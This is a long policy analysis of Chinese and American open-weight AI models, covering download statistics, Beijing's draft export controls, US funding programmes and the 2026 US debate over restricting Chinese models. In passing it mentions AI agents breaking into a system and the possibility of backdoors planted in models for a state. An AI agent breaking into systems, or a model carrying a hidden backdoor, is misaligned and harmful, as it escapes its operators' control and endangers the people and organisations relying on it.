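The Stanford account seems more accurate. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all keep some of their models closed, which they would be unlikely to do if Beijing required openness. The government can, however, stop a release. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the government's support may not last, and point to the crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020.

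### The loop through adoption abroad

Luong argues that open models strengthen China through two feedback loops, one in software and one in industry. The commission's staff wrote the paper, and the commissioners do not necessarily endorse it.

The software loop starts when a Chinese laboratory publishes a model. Developers around the world adopt it because it is good and cheap. In January 2026, for example, Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a common index of ability at about a quarter of the price. Some developers modify the model and publish their versions. Other laboratories learn from their work, the next generation of models improves, and more people adopt it.

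Plenty of evidence shows that people adopt and modify Chinese models. Between 8 November and 8 December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face were Chinese, and developers uploaded new versions of them at nearly twice the rate for American models.

Luong has less evidence that this activity improves the next Chinese model. One example is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into an Alibaba Qwen model and says can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. Another is a small video-captioning model that ByteDance fine-tuned from a Qwen model, which was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. These examples are evidence that Chinese companies save money by building on each other's work, but not that foreign users have improved Qwen.

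But this loop may be weak. Someone who runs Qwen on their own computer sends Alibaba no record of what they asked or where the model failed, whereas the operator of a closed service can study such records. Anyone can also use what the open community learns. Luong notes that two techniques DeepSeek helped popularise are now standard in leading models, including American ones.

### The loop through Chinese industry

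In the industrial loop, companies use open models in factories, warehouses and robots. For example, a manufacturer adapts an open model to a narrow task such as spotting defects and installs it on the production line. The line generates data that nobody could collect from the internet. The manufacturer uses the data to improve the model, which can then take on harder tasks and generate better data.

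Most of these models are small. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. If so, American export controls on advanced chips do little to slow this loop. Luong thinks the US government may therefore be restricting the wrong part of China's AI industry.

Much of the evidence concerns China's opportunity to do this. The country has a vast manufacturing base, and in 2020 the Communist Party formally classed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In 2023 the finance ministry issued standards that let companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong's most concrete case is a factory in Guangdong where data from high-definition cameras helped AI to inspect products. According to Huawei, which sells the equipment, repair rates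 fell by 20% and the factory saved more than 1 million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

The Guangdong case shows that AI can save a factory money, but not that the factory's data improved a model anyone else uses. Manufacturers have good reason to keep such data from their competitors. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". China also doesn't seem to be ahead in general AI use. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, against 28.3% in the United States, although its data for China were weaker.

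Still, the industrial loop matters for predicting Chinese policy. Alibaba needs to publish its weights abroad to win over foreign developers, but a factory in Guangdong only needs them to be available in China. If Beijing came to care mostly about industry, it could keep the best models inside the country and lose little.

### How far Chinese models have spread

Luong counts over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than for any Western model family. Just Security's count was twice as high, probably because it included every model with Qwen among its tags. Such counts can include compressed copies made to fit on a laptop as well as serious attempts to build new products.

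*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It tracks about 1,500 language models and counts a derivative only if its maker named one of them as the base and it has more than five downloads. It excludes copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. By this measure, Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Some spam got through the filter, especially in June 2024. A larger gap is that companies rarely publish the models they fine-tune for their own products, and those models are probably the most important commercially.

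Figures that show a Chinese lead help Lambert's campaign, but the list of models is public and other sources report similar findings. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivatives in September 2025 were based on Chinese models, though they took this figure from Lambert's project. US government evaluators also found that derivatives of Chinese models had overtaken those of American ones.

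Lambert and Brand put total downloads from Hugging Face by March 2026 at 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American ones and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models had overtaken American ones around the end of July 2025. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. The figures don't show where the downloaders live, but China restricts access to Hugging Face and has its own alternatives, so most of these downloads were probably made abroad.

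A download here means any request for a model's files, by a person or a program, so the totals can greatly misrepresent how much a model is used. If a bank downloads a large model once, copies it to its own servers and gives 50,000 employees access, that counts as one download. A small software company whose automatic test fetches a fresh copy of a tiny model 40 times a day adds 14,600 downloads in a year, even if nobody ever asks the model a real question.

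Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three-quarters of downloads. By 23 May 2026, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had been downloaded 108 million times, more than four times as often as DeepSeek's well-known R1.

The Chinese lead also comes largely from one company's models, Qwen, which account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. The other Chinese families together have about 208 million, less than half as many as Llama alone. When Lambert and Brand sorted models into seven classes by size, the most downloaded model was Chinese in only three, the two smallest and the largest. Meta and OpenAI had the most downloaded models in the other four.

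An earlier comparison by Meinhardt and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Chinese developers received 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, while American developers received 15.8%. The comparison covers a period when the Chinese lead was new, and it includes many kinds of model besides the language models that Lambert and Brand follow.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, can measure how many tokens (words or parts of words) each model handles. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the service, counts both what users send and what the models produce. It classifies models as open if their weights are public, and it includes Taiwan and Hong Kong in its "Chinese" category.

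Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's data to calculate that Chinese models handled 72.7% of open-model tokens in January 2026, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. The figure of 30% in the best weeks of 2025 measured their share of all use, including closed models. The data cover only the ten most popular open models each month, so Llama's fall from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August means only that it had dropped out of the top ten. The data also exclude companies that buy directly from a developer or run a model themselves.

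Users of hosted models switch models quickly. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. The phone maker Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 that had a 27.2% share by January. This is further evidence that open models don't lock users in.

The general public mostly uses American chatbots. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. These figures exclude phone apps and models built into other products, where cheap Chinese models are more likely to be used.

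| Measure | Result | Source | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads to March 2026 | 1.15 billion Chinese, 723 million American | Lambert and Brand | Use after the download |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% from Chinese models | Lambert and Brand | Private fine-tuning |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% Chinese | Lambert and Brand | Closed models and other hosts |
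| Website visits, August 2025 | 93% American | Luong | Apps and use inside other products |

Chinese models are therefore the usual choice for developers who want open weights. These developers' share of everyone who builds on AI is a separate question, but the most famous statistic on the subject does not distinguish between the two.

### The claim that 80% of start-ups use Chinese models

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said there was an 80% chance that entrepreneurs pitching to his firm were using a Chinese open-source model, *The Economist* reported in August 2025. On a quick reading, this seems to mean that 80% of all the start-ups he sees use one.

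Casado later explained on the social network X that he had meant start-ups that use open models. He put these at roughly 20 to 30% of the total. The share of all start-ups that use Chinese models is therefore much smaller:

- If 20% use open models, 0.80 × 0.20 = 16%.
- If 30% use open models, 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%.

So the claim implies that about one in six to one in four start-ups use a Chinese model. That estimate rests on one investor's rough impression of the companies that pitch to his firm, and no one has published a count to support it.

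Others often drop the qualification when they repeat the figure. Luong calls the figure a rough estimate but applies it to all "U.S. startups". Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*, a newsletter article, applies it to new AI start-ups in general. Ramaswamy and Perault, who write for Casado's firm, keep the restriction to people who build with open-source tools but present his guess as an established fact about developers. An American official who believed the widest version would overestimate the Chinese share by a factor of three to five.

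### Rules on services and content

China controls AI services at home much more tightly than it controls published weights. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images and other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and exclude prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the government. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

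The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so posting weights on an American website doesn't by itself seem to subject a developer to them. But most Chinese developers also offer a service in China, so they train political restrictions into their models, and these restrictions remain in the weights that foreigners download.

These rules mainly concern what Chinese users might read. They do not require developers to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack before publishing it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has paid some attention to this kind of danger. In September 2025 it released a framework for technical standards that emphasised the risks of open-source models. The framework is not binding, though, and the leading Chinese companies kept publishing their best models.

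### Xi Jinping on openness and control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded from this that China had committed to open weights whatever the risk.

Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who co-wrote the Stanford brief, thinks this is a misreading. Xi offered four views on AI, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and the 2023 measures commit the state to giving them equal emphasis. The phrase about open source also predates today's language models. It goes back to the 2017 plan, where it referred to open technology in general.

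On this reading, the Chinese government knows that openness and security can conflict, insists on both, and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. This fits the speech better than the view that Xi simply endorsed open release. It also makes the speech a poor guide to what officials would do about a particular model, because they could quote it to support either decision.

### From private talks to draft export controls

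Nine days before Xi spoke, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had been discussing restrictions with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. People familiar with the meetings said officials suggested limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether closed or open, and discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The restrictions might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear whether they would take effect.

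A group of Chinese legal experts had already outlined such a system at a meeting in May. Under their proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file some information, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Companies would have to withhold the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to use within China. A summary appeared in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, which gives the idea some standing but does not make it government policy.

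On 22 July Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. On 16 October the government published a formal proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and restrict that of the other 26 (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The banned exports would include the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

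Ordinary commercial models face much lighter treatment. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- The controls cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology.
- They do not cover foreign customers who reach a model through a website, an app or a programming interface.
- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt.
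- Exports of open-source technology that still need a licence would go through a simplified procedure.
- Companies had to register certain transfers from 16 October, before the final rules. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. It said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, presented the draft as a way to protect core technologies while China remained committed to openness.

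China's treatment of online services is the opposite of the US government's in June, when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's hosted models. Letting foreigners use hosted models makes sense as a safety measure, because a company can still cut off access later. It also serves commercial interests, since customers pay for services.

Published technology is exempt partly because nobody can recall it. How officials will treat a new model's first publication matters more. If the first upload counts as an export, a developer whose model contains restricted technology will need a licence beforehand, which the government could refuse. If the upload instead makes the technology public and therefore exempt, a company could escape the controls by publishing. The simplified licence for open-source exports suggests that the ministry intends the stricter reading, because there would otherwise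 be little need for such a licence.

### The case for expecting closure

*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thinks China may come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release, especially in open form. He reasons that open models are approaching the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos. Chinese officials were already worried that Washington might use Mythos against them. They would have at least as much reason to worry about a Chinese model that any criminal could download and use against Chinese companies.

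Beijing has also been tightening its control over the industry. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June the authorities issued strict new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. The government has also reportedly restricted some DeepSeek executives' travel, which suggests that it now treats their knowledge as a national asset. If so, it seems unlikely to let companies give away their best models indefinitely.

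The companies might also lose interest in releasing open models. Open release suits a company that is behind, but a leader that gives its models away can help competitors catch up. Meta moved away from open release in 2025, which Luong attributes partly to Chinese laboratories having used Llama to catch up. Alibaba or Moonshot could stop releasing open models for the same reason, without Beijing forcing them to.

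Trivium China, a policy research firm, described the commerce ministry's July talks as a move to restrict how far Chinese open models can spread. Takshashila similarly forecast later restrictions.

### Why Beijing has not closed its models

Webster doubts the popular theory that the Communist Party will eventually ban open weights for fear of dissidents. A dissident with a powerful model would still have to reach the public through Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor what they post. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a much more plausible trigger for a ban. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise think that a serious AI incident could lead the government to restrict open models quickly.

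Beijing has to weigh these dangers against what it would lose by restricting open models. They have put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract money and staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also put pressure on American companies' prices, which Webster thinks could appeal to leaders who resent American chip controls. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now. Even that has a drawback, because a foreign company choosing a model has to consider whether there will be another version.

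Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them unacceptably risky. The inference is reasonable, since the government could have stopped all three. But officials may not have examined the models closely enough to form a view, or they may have lacked a convenient procedure for stopping them, which export licensing would provide.

So far the draft has not kept the strongest models in China. Nineteen days after the proposal appeared, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which British testers put level with Mythos 5 at hacking. A Chinese open model had therefore reached roughly the level that Witzke expected to alarm Beijing. The British results came out almost five weeks after the release. If Chinese officials didn't have similar results of their own by the release date, they could not have known how capable a model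 they were allowing, and a licensing system would not have helped them.

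## American public funding, computing and export support for open models

The US government has spent little on open models. Its main award to an open-model developer is $75 million, about 1% of what one private start-up, Reflection AI, agreed in June and July 2026 to pay for computing. Chinese developers also took the lead in open models with little direct money from their government. Campaigners want the US government to do more because they doubt that companies will keep giving strong models away.

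### Why a free model is hard to pay for

Suppose a company spends $500 million to develop a model that costs $1 per million tokens to run. If the model is closed, the company can charge $3 and put the other $2 towards its development costs, which it recovers after selling 250 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights under a permissive licence, a hosting company that paid nothing for development can charge $1.10 and make a profit. The developer has to match that price, which leaves it ten cents per million tokens, so it would need to sell 5,000 trillion tokens to recover its development costs.

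Developers also have only a few months before competitors catch up, and they earn back a significant part of a frontier model's cost in that time, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in June by Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). A developer that publishes its weights on the first day loses that head start. If it sells access first and publishes the weights later, it keeps the income, but the open model is behind the frontier when it is released.

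Meta and Amazon partly address this through their licences. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes a similar clause for Ergo, with the same threshold. These clauses let the developer ask for a share of the hosts' income, but they also make the models less open than a free licence would.

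### What the ATOM Project asks for

The main campaign for more support is the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which Nathan Lambert started in August 2025 while he worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In his launch post on Interconnects, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Lambert called it a community movement and said he wasn't raising money or starting an organisation.

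The ATOM Project first aimed to create one American laboratory, according to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot. The project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry* now calls for several, with clusters of at least 10,000 leading AI chips. These laboratories would build open models that rank among the best in the world, along with smaller versions for less demanding uses, down to models that run on a phone. Ideally they would also publish the training data, code and intermediate versions so researchers could study how each model developed.

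The campaign wants the first results within 6 to 12 months and hopes that companies, charities and federal agencies will share the cost. It wants several laboratories because relying on one is risky. For years, Meta was the only large American company that regularly published its best models, and when Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, no other American company was ready to take its place. But the campaign warns against splitting the money into many small projects, since none would have enough chips to train a leading model.

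These recommendations concern chips, staff and licences rather than tests for dangerous abilities. Some signatories, including Ai2's chief executive and a research director at Nvidia, work for organisations that would probably benefit from such a programme.

### What $100 million buys

Slashdot reported in August 2025 that Lambert estimated access to 10,000 state-of-the-art chips would cost at least $100 million, excluding salaries and data. At $2 per chip per hour, roughly the rental price of an Nvidia H100 at the time, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for about seven months. Buying them would have cost at least $200 million.

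Seven months is enough to train a good model, but most of the work happens before the final training run, when researchers test designs and data mixtures. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases this exploratory work takes up 82% of the effort. At that ratio, a laboratory with $100 million of computing would have $18 million left for the final run.

Reflection's first model, Beam, gives some idea of 2026 costs. Marshall reports that the company used 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. That is about 7 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $4 per chip-hour, this stage alone would have cost about $28 million.

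Reflection has committed far more than that. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) lists a $6.3 billion computing deal with SpaceX and a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius. These deals presumably also cover later models and the cost of serving customers, so their total is much higher than the cost of Beam, but they show what a new company thinks it needs to compete. Lambert has also raised his estimate, writing in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026) that the cost of training a relevant model is moving from millions of dollars to billions.

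Reflection didn't catch up even with this computing. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. Amazon (2026) tested several open models on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and Beam solved 42% of the tasks while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 78%. Amazon was promoting its own model, which may have affected the comparison, but the gap between Beam and Kimi is large.

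So $100 million is no longer enough to compete with the best open models. It would still pay for a useful research model, but a laboratory that wants to keep up for several years probably needs at least ten times as much.

### The award to the Allen Institute

On 14 August 2025, ten days after the ATOM Project published its case, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, announced the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science project. According to both NSF and Ai2 (2025), $75 million comes from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, for a total of $152 million. Nvidia's share consists of technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*. Ai2 leads the project with four universities, and Peddie reports that it will last five years.

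NSF presented the award as putting the Action Plan into practice. But the award number is 2413244, and NSF numbers begin with the last two digits of the proposal's fiscal year, so Ai2 appears to have applied in fiscal year 2024, under President Biden. If so, neither the plan nor Lambert's campaign can have prompted the application.

Ai2 has to give away much more than Meta or Amazon does. Peddie reports that it will release the complete weights and training data, and Nvidia describes a pledge to offer the models and software to researchers free or at low cost. Ai2 already published its models this way.

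The announcement mentions no safety test and no procedure for withholding a dangerous model. NSF could probably have added either easily, because the award is a cooperative agreement, which keeps the agency closely involved in the work. The omission hardly matters for the models released so far. Ai2 lists Molmo 2, which can track objects in video and has a version with only 8 billion parameters, and Olmo Hybrid, a language model with a new design that in some cases needs about half as much training data. Neither is nearly as capable as the models that worry security agencies.

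The award may help safety research. Interconnects describes researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside a model, as some of the heaviest users of Ai2's Olmo models. With Olmo, they can also trace a behaviour back to the training data.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource spreads its support over many more people. NSF and other federal agencies launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft contribute to it. Researchers apply for computing time, data or credits to use commercial models. They don't have to publish a model in return, and many only want to study or use an existing one. The first call for proposals favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI, which affected which projects received help but didn't require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

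Lambert supports the programme and has campaigned to save it, but he doesn't expect it to produce a leading open model. According to Interconnects, dividing a big pool of chips among all of academia leaves too few in any one place. If 500 projects shared 10,000 chips equally, each would get 20. That is plenty for experiments on a small model, and Ai2's award helps give such researchers better models to experiment on.

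### The export programme

The export programme could involve much larger sums, though it isn't specifically for open models. On 23 July 2025, the day he published the Action Plan, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a complete package for foreign markets, with chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government selects priority packages and helps them obtain federal loans, guarantees, insurance against political risk and other finance. Through this support, American taxpayers take on some of the risk that a deal fails, although foreign customers pay for the product.

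The order doesn't require open release, so a group can offer a closed model. A package must include measures to secure its models and systems, and the companies must follow American export controls. These conditions help keep intruders out and the technology away from prohibited buyers, but they don't require anyone to test whether the model could help its users carry out an attack.

The packages could still help open developers make money. A host that only downloaded the weights can't easily match a deal that combines chips, hosting and a model, so the group selling the package can share its income with whoever trained the model. But the group will presumably offer a closed model if that earns more, unless the customer insists on open weights.

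In August 2026, a year after the Action Plan, the White House released a 24-page national security strategy for science and technology that doesn't mention open weights (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The strategy lists 15 critical areas, and 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because most of the entries are fields such as robotics, whereas open release is a way of distributing a model. The White House also says that its lists aren't comprehensive, and its science office still has to produce a separate AI plan.

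Federal agencies have also become customers. Forlini reports that Reflection agreed in May 2026 to supply its models to the Department of Energy and the Department of War. Contracts like these could matter more than a research grant to a start-up that gives its weights away.

### What American companies have released

In November 2025 the ATOM Project listed 13 organisations as clear players in American open models, including IBM, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Stanford University. One of the 13, Reflection, had not yet released an open model. The campaign thought the United States and China each had roughly 20 good developers of open models, but that American models had less impact because many were small or had more restrictive licences.

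Much larger American models followed in 2026. The table lists the main releases of both years, with the developer's stated commercial reason for each or, if it stated none, the most likely one.

| Model | Developer | Released | Stated or likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google | March 2025 | Attract developers with models that run on a single chip |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | Avoid dependence on a rival's technology |
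| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Reach users who want to run models themselves, and spread American AI |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | November 2025 | Give researchers a model they can study completely |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 2026 | Increase demand for Nvidia's chips |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | July 2026 | Sell tools for customising models |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | Widen access to AI and support safety research |
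| Beam | Reflection AI | October 2026 | Sell to companies and agencies that want control of their AI |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | Meet demand for an American open model and win cloud customers |

Reflection comes closest to making openness its whole business. Its chief executive told Constantin (2026) that customers can only own intelligence if it's open (*Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Reflection's Beam model has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so other hosts can sell it without paying Reflection.

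Amazon can make money from a free model by renting out the chips it runs on. The company says customers asked for open weights so that they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. But Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, where it runs fastest. Customers who want that speed will have to rent those chips from Amazon.

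Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company wants everyone to have access to the best models. However, Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. This makes commercial sense, since Meta can give away its second-best model without giving up the income from its best.

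Safety testing was also up to Meta. The company gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, tested it for the most severe risks, and concluded that it met Meta's own thresholds for release. It published detailed results on release day but promised the full evaluation report for later, too late for outsiders to use it to argue against the release.

### Is subsidy necessary?

The best evidence against subsidy comes from the autumn of 2026, when Meta, Reflection and Amazon published three large models in less than seven weeks without needing federal research grants. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo scored 74% on DeepSWE, close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 78%, and beat Kimi on Amazon's private software tests, but it did worse on most of the public tests. If companies will publish such models for their own reasons, the government could spend its money on something else.

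Lambert replies that those reasons may not last. Interconnects predicts that more companies will release small open models and fewer will release fully open ones near the frontier, because the best models are becoming too valuable to give away. Even Nvidia could cut back on open releases if its Nemotron models began to compete with its biggest customers, if its chip profits fell, or if the models became good enough to keep to itself. Lambert now expects companies that depend on open models to form a consortium and share the cost, each paying perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth. Competitors that pool their work may need antitrust assurances.

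This reply is stronger for fully open models than for open weights. Amazon can earn money when people run Ergo on its machines, but it's hard to see what the company would earn by publishing the training data, which would mostly help researchers and rivals. If 82% of the effort goes into exploration, publishing that work could also save other laboratories a lot of money. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, thinks China's open developers may already have this cost advantage. A subsidy achieves much less if companies would have released the models anyway.

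Hardware sellers would still receive a good share of any subsidy. Ai2's new cluster uses Nvidia chips, and so would most of the laboratories that the ATOM Project wants. But any programme that pays for computing has to buy it from some supplier, and Nvidia contributed slightly more than NSF to the Ai2 project. The government could ask for models that run well on several makers' chips, as Meta says Muse Spark Open does, so that public money doesn't tie users to one supplier.

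A more serious objection is that public funding is slow. Nine months passed between the announcement of Ai2's award and the start of its cluster, which is longer than AISI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models in cyber abilities. The award comes to about $30 million a year, including Nvidia's share, so it was unlikely to produce a rival to Kimi. Lambert hoped for more from concentrated funding, and he has some evidence that developers with less computing don't necessarily fall further behind. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his views in mid-2026, he was surprised that closed models had not extended their lead, given how much more computing their developers have, though he also found closed models more robust than open models with similar scores.

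A model that trails the frontier can still be very useful for research, and its marginal risk is low. The marginal risk would be higher for the world-leading models that the ATOM Project wants the government to help fund. NSF doesn't attach a safety condition to its funding, which does little harm while it funds models like Molmo 2 but would be a poor precedent for a programme that met Lambert's goals.

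## The 2026 American debate over restricting Chinese open models

A government can also help its own open models by keeping foreign ones out of its market. The Trump administration considered this in 2025, dropped the idea, and took it up again in July 2026 after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The administration had not banned Chinese models by mid-October, and in November it tightened controls on the chips that Chinese companies use for training.

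### Kimi K3 and the revival of old plans

Moonshot began offering K3 as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. One independent index ranked it third among all models, another ranked it second, and a comparison of web-interface coding ranked it first (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best proprietary models. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Even at four bits per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Almost anyone can store a copy, but most users need a hosting company to run it.

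On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its anonymous sources described four plans from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.
- Commerce also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.
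- The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and officials more worried about security had gained influence.

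The public threats began the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. A White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). On 24 July, Uren thought the government seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies.

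The administration at first took a different approach. In early August it finished a voluntary framework for testing models before release and left open models out of it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that officials seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. In July one source had described an alternative to a ban, in which officials would encourage American open models and publicise the security weaknesses of Chinese ones. The August decision fits that approach, but the administration didn't announce that it had abandoned restrictions, and Axios called the question of Chinese models "far from resolved".

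### What each restriction could do

The 2025 plans and the purchasing bans that Congress took up in the autumn make five options in total. They apply to different people, and none can delete the copies that users abroad already have.

| Option | Whom it binds | Effect on copies already downloaded in the US | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklisting | Anyone who supplies the laboratory with goods or technology under US export rules | None | Security, and punishment for alleged theft |
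| Liability for hosts | American companies that run the model for customers | Hosts might stop offering them | Security and protection |
| Purchasing ban | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Agencies would have to remove them | Mainly security |
| Security advisory | Nobody | Users might choose to stop using them | Security, with some protection |
| Supply-chain rule | American distributors and perhaps users | Could forbid use, but would be hard to enforce in private | Security and protection |

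The cyber abilities that alarmed Washington are a poor reason to restrict only Chinese models, because criminals could get the same help with hacking from an equally capable American model. A ban inside the United States would also leave K3 available to hackers elsewhere. A backdoor planted for the Chinese state, or a developer that had to obey Beijing, would be a danger specific to Chinese models.

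Trade blacklisting is probably the most misunderstood option. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) summarises the law behind the list, which lets Commerce restrict exports and transfers *to* a listed party. Someone who downloads a model receives a file from the laboratory and doesn't have to send anything back. Axios nonetheless wrote that blacklisting would effectively stop Americans from accessing a laboratory's models without a licence. Commerce put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, under its older name, Zhipu, yet in July 2026 the American company Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

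A listing can make it harder for a laboratory to buy American technology for its next model and may deter American business partners. Diplomacy also affects who gets listed. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reported that an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions.

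Making hosts liable would affect more American users. Nobody can currently guarantee that a model with trillions of parameters contains no backdoor, so most hosts would probably drop Chinese models rather than accept the risk. A company with enough hardware could still run K3 itself. American developers would gain customers whether or not Chinese models were unsafe, which makes this option look quite protectionist.

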